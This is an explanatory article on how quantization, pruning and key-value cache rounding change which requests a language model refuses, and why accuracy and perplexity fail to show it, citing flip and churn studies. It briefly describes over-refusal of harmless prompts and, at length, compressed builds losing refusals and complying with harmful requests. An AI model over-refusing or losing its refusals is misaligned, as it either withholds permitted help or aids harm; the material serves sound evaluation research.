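# Why aggregate accuracy and perplexity hide safety changes in compressed language models

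## What compression changes and how compressed models are checked

Compressing a language model means making a smaller copy that behaves as much like the original as possible. Most of a model's size comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Llama-3.1-8B, a free model from Meta with about eight billion weights, takes up 14.96 GiB at 16 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy takes up 4.58 GiB and generates text about two and a half times as fast, according to the documentation for *quantize*, the compression tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. People with modest laptops can often run only a compressed copy.

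The *baseline* is the original model at full precision, usually 16 bits. A *build* is one compressed copy of it, made by one method with one set of settings. Anyone who publishes or downloads a build wants to know whether it is still, for practical purposes, the same model. They usually check its accuracy on benchmark questions and its perplexity on a sample of ordinary text, but neither measures which requests the model refuses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) observe in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that people usually accept a quantized model when its task accuracy stays close to the original's.

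### Rounding the weights

Quantization, the most common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. For example, a block might contain the four weights 0.33, −0.80, 0.17 and 0.04. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple scheme in which the step between neighbouring values is the largest absolute weight in the block divided by 2^(N−1), where N is the number of bits. With N = 4, the step is 0.80 / 8 = 0.10. Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives the integers 3, −8, 2 and 0, which are stored in the file with the step. When the model runs, the program multiplies each integer by the step and uses the results, 0.30, −0.80, 0.20 and 0, as the weights.

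| Original weight | 8-bit copy | 4-bit copy | 2-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.331 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.17 | 0.169 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum: −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

The sum in the last row is what an artificial neuron would compute if all four inputs were 1. The rounding errors partly cancel at 4 bits, but at 2 bits half the weights are rounded to zero.

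Formats used in practice apply this method to small blocks of weights, because the largest weight in a block sets the rounding step for the whole block. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) reports that the simplest 4-bit format in llama.cpp uses blocks of 32 weights. It also gives the standard approximation that each extra bit halves the step and so cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter.

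Plain rounding works well at 8 bits but poorly at 3, and the better-known methods were designed to work better at low bit widths. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column. After each step, it adjusts the weights not yet rounded so that the layer's output on some sample text stays close to the original. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) uses sample text to find the inputs that carry the largest signals, then scales up the weights attached to them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

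GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and labels such as Q4_K_M and Q2_K name quantization schemes within it. The digit is the nominal number of bits per weight, K marks a family that groups weights into blocks of 256 with smaller blocks inside, and M stands for the medium-sized variant. The actual number of bits per weight is higher because each block also stores its scales and some parts of the model stay at higher precision. According to llama.cpp's figures, Llama-3.1-8B uses 4.89 bits per weight in Q4_K_M and 3.16 in Q2_K.

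8-bit loading converts a model to lower precision as the computer reads it into memory. The version in *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) keeps about 0.1% of the feature dimensions, those with extreme values, in 16 bits and cuts memory use by roughly half. The bitsandbytes software library, which includes this method, also offers a 4-bit option called NF4. Many published safety comparisons use these two options because each can be turned on with a single setting in the most common Python toolkit for language models.

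Key-value cache quantization leaves the weights unchanged and reduces the precision of the intermediate results (keys and values) that a model stores for every earlier token to avoid computing them again. With many users or long conversations, this cache can take more memory than the model itself. *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) rounds it to 2 bits. The rounding errors affect the model's record of the conversation, including any instructions it started with.

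Pruning removes weights by setting them to zero. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Wanda, a method that scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. After Wanda removed half the weights, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 67.03% on seven tasks, down from 67.08%, while the 7-billion-weight version lost about three and a half points.

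AWQ and Wanda both use sample text to decide which weights to protect, and both take it from the large collections of general text used to train language models. Such methods are therefore designed to preserve the model's internal computations on ordinary prose, and neither AWQ nor Wanda checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Accuracy and perplexity

Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of test questions a model gets right. For a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, which covers school and professional subjects, the scoring program compares the letter the model chose with the answer key.

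Perplexity needs no questions. The program feeds the model a reference text and notes, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens) ).

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that average is the perplexity, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a build gives the second token 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged, its perplexity is 4.31, a worse score, since lower perplexity is better. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documentation names the test portion of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the customary reference text.

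Kurt measured both numbers for 13 builds of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy column below averages five tests: grade-school math, commonsense completion, following formatting instructions, general knowledge, and resistance to common misconceptions.

| Version | Size reduction | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (16-bit) | – | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 69.41 | 7.33 |
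| Q5_0 | 65% | 69.92 | 7.43 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 69.15 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 65.49 | 8.96 |

Q4_K_M passes easily by the usual standard, losing a third of a point of accuracy while perplexity rises about 3%. Q3_K_S looks damaged. Q5_0 scores slightly better than the model it was made from, though Kurt warns that this may be noise. Kurt did not test Q2_K, but for the earlier Llama 3 8B, the llama.cpp project reports a perplexity of 6.23 for the baseline, 6.41 for Q4_K_M and 9.75 for a plain Q2_K build.

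Developers have decent reasons for relying on these numbers. No one has to read the model's outputs, and new methods can be compared directly with old ones because everybody reports the same tests and the same Wikipedia text. Perplexity is also precise, because every token counts as a measurement; the stated uncertainty on that 6.23 is about 0.04. It also catches broken methods. When Dettmers and colleagues applied the simplest 8-bit rounding to a 13-billion-weight model, perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, and their own method brought it back to 12.45. They call perplexity "a highly robust measure that is very sensitive to quantization degradation", and Frantar and colleagues describe it as "a very stringent accuracy metric".

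Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) write in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that reported accuracy is the predominant way to validate a compression method. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger find that much of the literature concentrates on WikiText perplexity and tests of factual knowledge. Perplexity is an awkward measure for chat models because, according to llama.cpp's documentation, fine-tuning typically worsens it even as people rate the output higher.

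### Refusal

After its first round of training, on web text and books, a model does not reliably refuse harmful requests. It continues the text in whatever way seems likely. Developers then train it to refuse by fine-tuning it on example conversations, some of which include polite refusals of harmful requests. They usually train it further on comparisons, in which human raters or another model pick the better of two replies, to reward it for both declining dangerous requests and helping with harmless ones. The resulting behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and arithmetic, so rounding those weights alters it too. A company that hosts a model can add separate filters, but a person running a downloaded build often has only the model's own refusals as a safeguard.

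A model can answer a request it should refuse, which is called *harmful compliance* or *under-refusal*, or it can refuse a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*. A model that refused everything would have no harmful compliance but would be useless, so a safety evaluation needs to measure both errors. Von Rad and colleagues therefore give separate scores for refusal of misuse, exaggerated safety (their name for over-refusal), and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to trick a model out of refusing.

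Researchers measure these errors with fixed sets of prompts. Two of these sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, test for harmful compliance. AdvBench contains 520 short, blunt instructions to do something harmful. HarmBench has several hundred harmful requests sorted by subject, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. Its requests tend to be more specific than AdvBench's, and some come with a background passage.

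XSTest is mainly a test for over-refusal. Of its 450 prompts, 250 are harmless but sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program, and the other 200 are unsafe, for contrast. OR-Bench also tests for over-refusal, using about 80,000 harmless prompts that a language model wrote to look risky. It includes a harder subset of around a thousand prompts and a smaller group of harmful prompts that a model should refuse.

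Reading thousands of replies by hand is impractical, so a program labels them. A *detector* is a rule, usually a list of phrases like "I cannot help". Abbas and colleagues began with a detector that counted a reply as a refusal if any of 30 phrases occurred in its first 200 characters. A *judge* is a language model or trained classifier that reads the reply and labels it. WildGuard, a judge with seven billion weights, labels refusal and harmfulness separately, which is useful because a reply can be neither a refusal nor harmful, as when a small model rambles. Both detectors and judges mislabel some replies.

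### Comparing a build with its baseline, prompt by prompt

The simplest safety comparison sets the baseline's refusal rate beside the build's. A *paired comparison* keeps more information. It gives both models the same prompts and sorts each prompt by what the two of them did:

| | Build refuses | Build answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline refuses** | a | b |
| **Baseline answers** | c | d |

Each letter is a count of prompts, and the counts add up to the whole set. The baseline refused a + b prompts and the build refused a + c. The prompts in b and c are *flips*, where compression changed the outcome. On harmful prompts, b counts the refusals the build has lost and c counts those it has gained. On harmless prompts, b counts improvements and c counts new over-refusals. The same table describes a knowledge test if "refuses" becomes "correct" and "answers" becomes "wrong". Equal scores on that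 test mean only that b equals c, and both may be large.

Matching the baseline on accuracy and perplexity can be good evidence that a compressed model is still safe, but only under two assumptions. Rounding changes nearly every weight, and refusal depends on the same weights as everything else, so serious damage would probably show up somewhere in thousands of test questions and a few hundred thousand tokens of Wikipedia. This reasoning assumes that steady totals reflect steady behaviour on individual items. It also assumes that refusal is at least as robust as the abilities the benchmarks test, which is far from obvious because developers added refusal late in training.

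## How changed answers cancel out in an accuracy score

A model's score can stay steady while its answers change, because each question it newly gets right makes up for one it newly gets wrong. Suppose a baseline answers 600 of 1,000 test questions correctly and one of its builds answers 595. Compression seems to have cost five questions. The item-by-item results might look like this:

| | Build correct | Build wrong | Total |
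|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline correct** | 530 | 70 | 600 |
| **Baseline wrong** | 65 | 335 | 400 |
| **Total** | 595 | 405 | 1,000 |

The build has lost 70 correct answers and gained 65, so 135 questions have flipped while the score has moved by five.

With the letters of the paired comparison, now taken as shares of all questions, a is what both models get right, b is the losses and c is the gains, so

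net change = (a + c) − (a + b) = c − b

churn = b + c

In the example, the net change is −0.5 points and the churn is 13.5%. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) applies the same formulas for net change and churn to quantized models that answer questions about images. A reader who has both figures can calculate the losses, b, as half of (churn − net change) and the gains, c, as half of (churn + net change).

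An unchanged accuracy score can hide a lot of churn, meaning questions that only one of the two models answers correctly. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the limits using correctness agreement, the share of questions both models answer correctly. Churn equals the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the agreement. If both models score 60%, their agreement can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so churn can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Higher scores leave less room for churn, and if both models score 95%, it is at most 10%.

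Correctness agreement is easy to misread. For a build of Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, Rababah and colleagues report an agreement of 0.682 and conclude that 31.8% of decisions flipped, but that remainder includes questions both models got wrong. With accuracies of 80.8% and 71.0%, the formula gives a churn of 15.4%, about half as much. Even this figure is a doubtful measure of compression damage. Their 8-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B scores 17 points below its baseline on the same questions, and its perplexity is about a quarter higher. Kurt found almost no change in accuracy or perplexity for the chat version of that model in the same format. Most likely, Rababah and colleagues tested the baselines and the builds under different settings, which would make their measurements unreliable but would not affect their algebra.

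### Flips on standard benchmarks

Dutta and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. They tested mainly the chat versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) and Yi (6 and 34 billion) under six quantization schemes, three at 8 bits and three at 4. The seven tasks were MMLU, two sets of science questions, two tests of everyday common sense, one of working out what pronouns refer to, and one of predicting the last word of a passage. They summarise the accuracy changes as 0–2% and the flips as reaching 13.6%. The 13.6% comes from an 8-bit build of the smallest Llama 2, which lost 2.36 points on MMLU, slightly more than the accuracy range they give.

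Their results for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on MMLU are more typical. The baseline scored 63.17%. The last two columns below follow from the formulas for b and c.

| Build | Net change (points) | Churn | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −0.01 | 0.26% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.55 | 3.32% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.24 | 3.73% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.76 | 4.05% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
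| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.45 | 4.26% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −0.78 | 5.65% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The 8-bit GPTQ build, which rounds only the weights, flipped almost no answers. The other two 8-bit schemes also round the signals passing between layers, and each flipped more than ten times as many answers. Nobody could have told these builds apart with any confidence from accuracy alone.

Flips were more common on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that the model has to work through in writing. Command R+, a large model from Cohere, scored 69.522% both at full precision and after 8-bit loading, yet 12.4% of the problems flipped, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. Cancellation hides severe damage less well than moderate damage. At 4 bits, gains were still 6.2% of the problems but losses rose to 25.5%, and the score fell to 50.3%.

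Pruning showed the same pattern. Dutta and colleagues used Wanda to remove a growing share of the weights from the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, but flips rose steadily. They also deleted whole layers from the end of the model, a method earlier researchers had defended because benchmark scores held up. The number of flips grew almost linearly with the number of layers removed.

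These counts leave out questions on which the two models choose different wrong answers. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%.

A build that loses 70 answers and gains 65 is arguably about as capable as before, and a user may have no reason to prefer the baseline's particular mistakes. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark. But they argue that a build is supposed to replace the baseline on everything else too, so its distance from the baseline matters as well as its ability. They tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten. All six builds of the largest Llama 2 scored between 6.80 and 7.23, below the baseline's 7.43. Results for the smaller models were mixed, and one 13-billion-weight build gained a third of a point, which Dutta and colleagues attributed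 to noise in GPT-4's marking. Flips are therefore some warning of worse writing in the larger models, but they don't establish it.

### Why gains nearly match losses

It's odd that nearly as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The largest Llama 2 gets most MMLU questions right, so random changes should affect more correct answers than wrong ones. Each question also has three wrong options and only one right one, so a random change is more likely to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

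The bitsandbytes 4-bit build of this model changed 8.08% of all answers, including changes from one wrong option to another. If every answer had been equally likely to change, and each changed answer had switched to one of the other three options at random, 5.10% of the questions would have gone from right to wrong and 0.99% from wrong to right. The score would have dropped by about four points, but it actually dropped by 0.78 points.

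Wrong answers change more often than correct ones partly because a model's top two choices tend to be closer in probability when it is wrong. Dutta and colleagues measured this gap on each question and found that it averaged 0.758 when the baseline was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Rounding the weights slightly shifts the probabilities of all four options, and a small shift can swap the top two only if they were already close. The compressed build changed 5.0% of the baseline's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. In the larger models, wrong answers usually changed at least twice as often as correct ones, though in the smallest Llama 2 the ratio was closer to 1.5.

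Dutta and colleagues add that a changed wrong answer becomes correct slightly more often than the one time in three expected by chance, but their own figures imply that it happens roughly half the time. The baseline was wrong on 36.8% of the questions, and 13.2% of those answers changed, which is 4.86% of the whole test. If one in three of these had become correct, the gain would have been 1.62% of the test and the score would have fallen by about a point and a half, twice the measured drop. The measured gain was about 2.44% of the test, roughly half of the 4.86%.

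| Assumption | Lost | Gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely to change, new answer random | 5.10% | 0.99% | −4.11 |
| Wrong answers change more often, new answer random | 3.16% | 1.62% | −1.54 |
| Measured | 3.22% | 2.44% | −0.78 |

The same arithmetic gives landing rates between 43% and 60% for all five chat models under this 4-bit scheme. A changed answer will usually move to the model's second choice. If a model has learned something about a subject, its second choice will often be correct when its first is wrong, which would explain rates well above a third.

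The number of wrong answers that compression corrects need not equal the number of correct answers it makes wrong. The number corrected depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with, how easily those answers change, and how often the new answer is correct. In most of these measurements, slightly more answers become wrong than become correct.

### How common this is in published results

Most of the models Dutta and colleagues tested date from 2023. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) checked whether the pattern holds more widely by collecting question-by-question results that others had published. The collection has 1,707 pairs, each with a baseline and a build on one task, and the models range from 1.3 billion to 405 billion weights. Singh kept a pair only if at least 99% of the questions shared by the baseline and the build had identical prompt text. Some leaderboard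 entries failed at an earlier stage because the baseline and the build had answered entirely different sets of questions, which nobody could have seen from the scores.

Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median absolute net change of 2.2 points. The ratio within a typical pair was lower, at 3.85, excluding pairs with identical scores.

| | Pairs | Median churn | Median net change (points) |
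|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' builds of 2023-era models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 |
| One vendor's builds of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 |

The newer builds changed about a third as many answers as the older ones, which is an improvement. But the net change in accuracy also fell to about a third, so the scores still reflected only about a fifth of the changed answers.

In 145 pairs the build's accuracy was identical to the baseline's, but in 128 of those some answers had flipped. The most extreme case was a volunteer's GPTQ build of a 7-billion-weight model, tested on one MMLU subject with only 198 questions. 34 answers (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right, so a model card could truthfully have reported no change in accuracy even though a third of the answers had flipped. If each of those 68 flips had been equally likely to go either way, an exact tie would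 occur about one time in ten. Singh therefore treats this case as an illustration and puts more weight on the median churn of 7.2% across all 145 pairs.

The collection isn't a random sample of compressed models. The older results cover only models for which someone chose to submit both versions to a leaderboard, and a single company produced and tested the newer builds. Some of the flips would also have appeared without compression, because repeated runs of the same model can differ.

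Cancellation can be even stronger between two compressed builds. Singh tested 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 maths problems, repeating the comparison with five different draws of the sample text used for compression. GPTQ averaged 74.28% and AWQ 73.70%, a gap of 0.58 points, but 9.1% of the answers were right only under GPTQ and 8.5% only under AWQ. Across eight combinations of model and test, the median churn was 12.7 times the net difference, and in five of the eight, changing the sample text could reverse which method scored higher. Scores may therefore be a weak basis for choosing between two 4-bit builds.

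### Which answers flip

Several papers from 2026 have turned the observation about margins into something closer to a theory. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) studies reward models, which score replies so that developers can train other models to prefer the better one. It treats quantization as random noise added to the margin m between two replies:

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair with no margin has a 50% chance of flipping, which falls to 16% at a margin of one σ and 2.3% at two. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below two σ. The formula was less accurate for language models acting as judges. In one case it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, many of them at margins where the noise should have had little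 effect.

To predict how many decisions will flip in total, one needs to know how many sit close to the boundary. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined next-token choices in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models and used the approximation

share flipped ≈ (density of margins near zero) × (average shift in margin) / 2

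The formula divides by two because only a shift towards the boundary can cause a flip. Compression lowered the margins of close decisions 50.4% of the time, about as often as it raised them. If 1% of a model's choices have margins below 0.1, the density is 0.1 per unit, and an average shift of 0.2 would flip about 1% of all choices. Quantization, pruning and random noise all followed nearly the same curve when they disturbed the model's probabilities by the same amount. Compression seems to affect close decisions much like a random disturbance.

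Researchers disagree about how compression changes margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* that margins shrink roughly linearly, and they used the fit to predict flip rates for 16 models. *Sirius-Tiamat* found a nearly constant shift in its own tests, but these used a much smaller model that picks from listed options and never writes text. Under either finding, answers with narrow margins are the most likely to flip.

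*Sirius-Tiamat* reports that deleting the top eight of its model's 28 layers changed 2.5% of the model's answers on the kinds of task it was trained for, but 24.2% on unfamiliar public benchmarks, where it was close to guessing. A flip rate measured on one set of questions is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another set where the model is less certain.

Margins may also explain what a flipped decision turns into. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as customer-service agents that solve a caller's problem by calling software tools. On telecoms tasks, 4-bit quantization lowered the success rate of Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, from 66.7% to 65.4%, a difference well within the paper's uncertainty. Compared task by task, the quantized model did worse than the original on 33 tasks, better on 26 and the same on 55. The share of its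 tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Only three of these 1,646 calls used a name the original model had never tried. This fits the idea that quantization tips close decisions towards errors the model was already prone to, but Jang and colleagues didn't record token probabilities and call their evidence for the margin account indirect.

The success rate also held up here because the benchmark let an agent make ten failed calls before ending the conversation, and the build usually recovered in time. If successes had been limited to conversations with at most two failed calls, a gap of 16.7 points would have opened. Of ten combinations of model and task type, only this one had a large rise in errors.

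### From knowledge questions to refusals

None of these experiments tested whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Flips on MMLU or GSM8K prove that a compressed model behaves differently from its baseline, but not that its refusals have changed. The model could in principle get hundreds of chemistry and history questions wrong that it used to get right, while still refusing exactly the same requests as before.

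The margin account gives a reason to expect some refusals to survive compression. *QuantiBias* (2026), a benchmark for biased output caused by quantization, reports that refusals of openly harmful requests stayed intact at lower precision while bias in open-ended replies got worse. It attributes this to the wide margins on those refusals, and says that behaviour with narrow margins changes first. Flips also occur on tests closer to safety than school subjects are. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that 13% to 21% of responses flipped on three bias tests, even where the overall bias score showed no significant change.

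Changed answers can also cancel out in a refusal rate, but how many can cancel depends on the prompts. If a baseline refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, a build can gain at most two refusals, so losing ten would lower the refusal rate by at least eight points, which anyone measuring it would notice. If the baseline refuses 60 of 100 borderline requests, the build could lose 15 refusals and gain 15 others, leaving the rate unchanged. Margins are also likely to be narrow on borderline requests.

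## Why perplexity barely registers a change in refusal

Perplexity can detect changes too small to alter any benchmark answer, but it is a poor measure of changes in refusal. Rises in some tokens' probabilities offset falls in others, much as newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones in accuracy. A refusal can also depend on a single token, which hardly affects an average over a long text. Perplexity is usually measured on text that contains no refusals, and compression methods are designed to perform well on the same kind of text, so neither the compression nor the evaluation covers them.

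### Opposite changes cancel

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, the geometric mean is 0.5 and the perplexity is 2. If a compressed version gives the same tokens 0.25 and 1.0, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.0) = 0.5 and the perplexity is still 2, although one probability has halved and the other has doubled.

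Dutta and colleagues argue that something similar happens on real text. For four quantization schemes, they plotted how much each WikiText-2 token's log-probability changed. The changes were roughly symmetric around zero, as if quantization had added random noise to the baseline's log-probabilities. To show how much such noise could hide, they added artificial noise to the chat version of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2.

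| Noise (standard deviation) | Perplexity | Tokens guessed correctly | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% | 0 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% | 1.86 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% | 5.67 |

KL divergence, in the last column, measures how far the altered next-token probabilities lie from the original ones.

The constant perplexity exaggerates how little perplexity responds to noise. A model's next-token probabilities must add up to one. Strong noise greatly raises the probabilities of some of the thousands of unlikely tokens, so scaling the total back to one lowers the probability of the token that actually comes next. With that rescaling, the average loss (the average negative log-probability in the perplexity formula) would rise by about as much as the KL divergence, and perplexity in the last row would be roughly 1,650. The 5.70 must therefore come from noisy values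 that no longer add up to one. Dutta and colleagues call the noise an analogy and leave open whether compression behaves this way.

How much can cancel in a real model depends on who wrote the text. Take a position where the baseline gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the build gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The build's loss is 0.693 higher whenever the text continues with A and 0.405 lower whenever it continues with B. If the baseline itself wrote the text, A and B come up equally often, and the loss rises by 0.144 on average. That is exactly the KL divergence between the two models at this position:

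KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p is the baseline's distribution and q is the build's. KL divergence is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the changes can't cancel completely on the baseline's own text, though they can on other text. If Wikipedia continued with A at 37% of such positions, the average loss would not change, and if A were rarer, the build would score better than the baseline. Perplexity usually rises a little after compression, so the changes probably cancel only partly on Wikipedia text.

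### One token among a hundred thousand

A model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" will probably refuse and one that opens with "Sure" will probably comply. Suppose the original model gives the refusing opening a probability of 0.55 and the complying one 0.45, and compression reverses these values. If the program always picks the most likely token, the reply will probably change from a refusal to an answer.

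When the probability of the refusing token falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the loss on that token rises by ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If that token is one of 100,000 in the reference text, the average loss rises by 0.000002, and a perplexity of 7.32 becomes 7.320015. llama.cpp reported an uncertainty of 0.04 for a perplexity of about this size, which is more than two thousand times the change. A hundred such drops in the same text would raise perplexity only to about 7.3215.

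Perplexity also doesn't measure how a changed token affects the rest of a reply. The scoring program always continues with the reference text, even where the model would have chosen a different token, so that choice has no effect on later predictions. In a real reply, one changed token can change everything after it.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded the key-value cache, the model's stored record of the conversation so far, to 4 bits. They then measured where replies that had changed from refusal to compliance first differed from the originals. In Mistral-7B, 50 replies changed, and the first difference came at the sixth token in the median case and by the tenth in 82% of cases. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all 465 changed replies differed at the first token, but that model's perplexity had risen to almost 45,000, so it was probably too damaged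 to write anything like its old replies.

### Wikipedia contains no refusals

The calculation above overstates how much perplexity responds to a change in refusal, because it assumes that the reference text includes a refusal. WikiText consists of encyclopedia articles, which contain no user requests or assistant replies. An article about explosives may share vocabulary with a harmful request, but the correct next token always continues the article, so perplexity on WikiText never measures the probability of refusing.

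Models that haven't learned to refuse can even have better perplexity on Wikipedia text. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 7.23 for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and 6.14 for the model before fine-tuning, which is 15% lower and therefore better. But the chat version does much better on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with 62.6% against 50.3%.

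Compression could also partly undo the fine-tuning, and the resulting improvement on Wikipedia could offset some of the harm from rounding. Wee and colleagues describe unsafe replies after quantization as a return to the untuned model's behaviour. But they infer this from what the compressed models do, and a model could also refuse less often without moving closer to its untuned version.

### Compression methods aim at the same text

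Many quantization methods choose how to round a layer by minimising its *reconstruction error*, the squared difference between the layer's original output and its output after rounding:

E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

The compression method rounds a layer's weights in a way that minimises the error in the layer's output, measured only on the inputs the layer receives when the model reads some sample text. An error that shows up on harmful requests but hardly affects ordinary prose adds almost nothing to this measure, so the method does little to prevent it. In the experiments by Wee and colleagues, the sample text was 128 passages from WikiText-2, which also supplied the perplexity test. A good perplexity score therefore mostly confirms that the method kept the error small on that kind of text.

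Wee and colleagues tried changing the objective. Their method, alignment-aware quantization, adjusts how the numbers in each layer are scaled and rotated before rounding, so as to minimise

L = KL(chat model ‖ build) − 0.75 × KL(untuned model ‖ build).

The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model, using the 500 tokens to which the chat model gives the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the untuned model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and untuned models differ most. The sample text still comes from Wikipedia, and the method needs no harmful prompts. The table compares this objective with two conventional ones on Llama-3.1-8B, with both weights and activations at 4 bits.

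| Objective | Reconstruction error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit chat model) | – | 7.23 | 68.25% | 62.6% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.4374 | 8.37 | 62.21% | 57.2% |
| KL divergence from the chat model | 0.4489 | 8.28 | 62.33% | 58.0% |
| Alignment-aware | 0.4564 | 8.41 | 62.73% | 60.1% |

The build with the best safety score has the worst perplexity and the largest reconstruction error of the three, but the gaps are small. When Wee and colleagues varied the 0.75 in their formula, the safety score rose from 58.1% at 0.5 to 60.1% at 0.75, then fell to 59.0% at 1.0. They adopted 0.75, the setting that scored highest on this same test. SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe option from a list, not whether it refuses a request. Their evidence on refusal comes from Qwen2-7B, where the alignment-aware build resisted AdvBench attacks better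 than builds made by other methods.

Perplexity and safety both worsen when compression severely damages a model. Plain GPTQ, which isn't designed for this setting, raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity to 60.80 and cut its SafetyBench score to 36.6%. But perplexity is poor at distinguishing between compressed models that all look acceptable.

### Perplexity and refusal in eleven models

The cache study by Xu and colleagues is the most direct test of perplexity against refusal. They tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the key-value cache, to between 8 and 2 bits. The 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench, XSTest and an instruction-following test, plus 63 prompts of their own. The models always output the most likely token, and WildGuard labelled the replies. They measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia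 articles.

The main measure is the *conditional flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts refused by the baseline that the compressed build answers. In the notation of the paired comparison, it is b / (a + b). The table shows this rate for AdvBench.

| Model | Cache | Baseline perplexity | Build perplexity | Ratio | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4-bit | 10.02 | 10.25 | 1.02 | 0.0% |
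| Gemma-2-9B | 4-bit | 7.73 | 7.85 | 1.02 | 0.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 4-bit | 5.30 | 5.45 | 1.03 | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 5.22 | 5.37 | 1.03 | 15.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 3-bit | 6.43 | 30.96 | 4.8 | 1.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3-bit | 5.54 | 27.41 | 4.9 | 43.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 6.52 | 44,985 | 6,900 | 90.3% |

The rise in perplexity did not show how many of its refusals a model had lost. In the first four builds, perplexity rose by only 2% or 3%, but the share of refusals lost ranged from none to 15.2%. Perplexity rose almost fivefold in both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but the share of refusals lost was about 25 times as large in Phi as in LLaMA.

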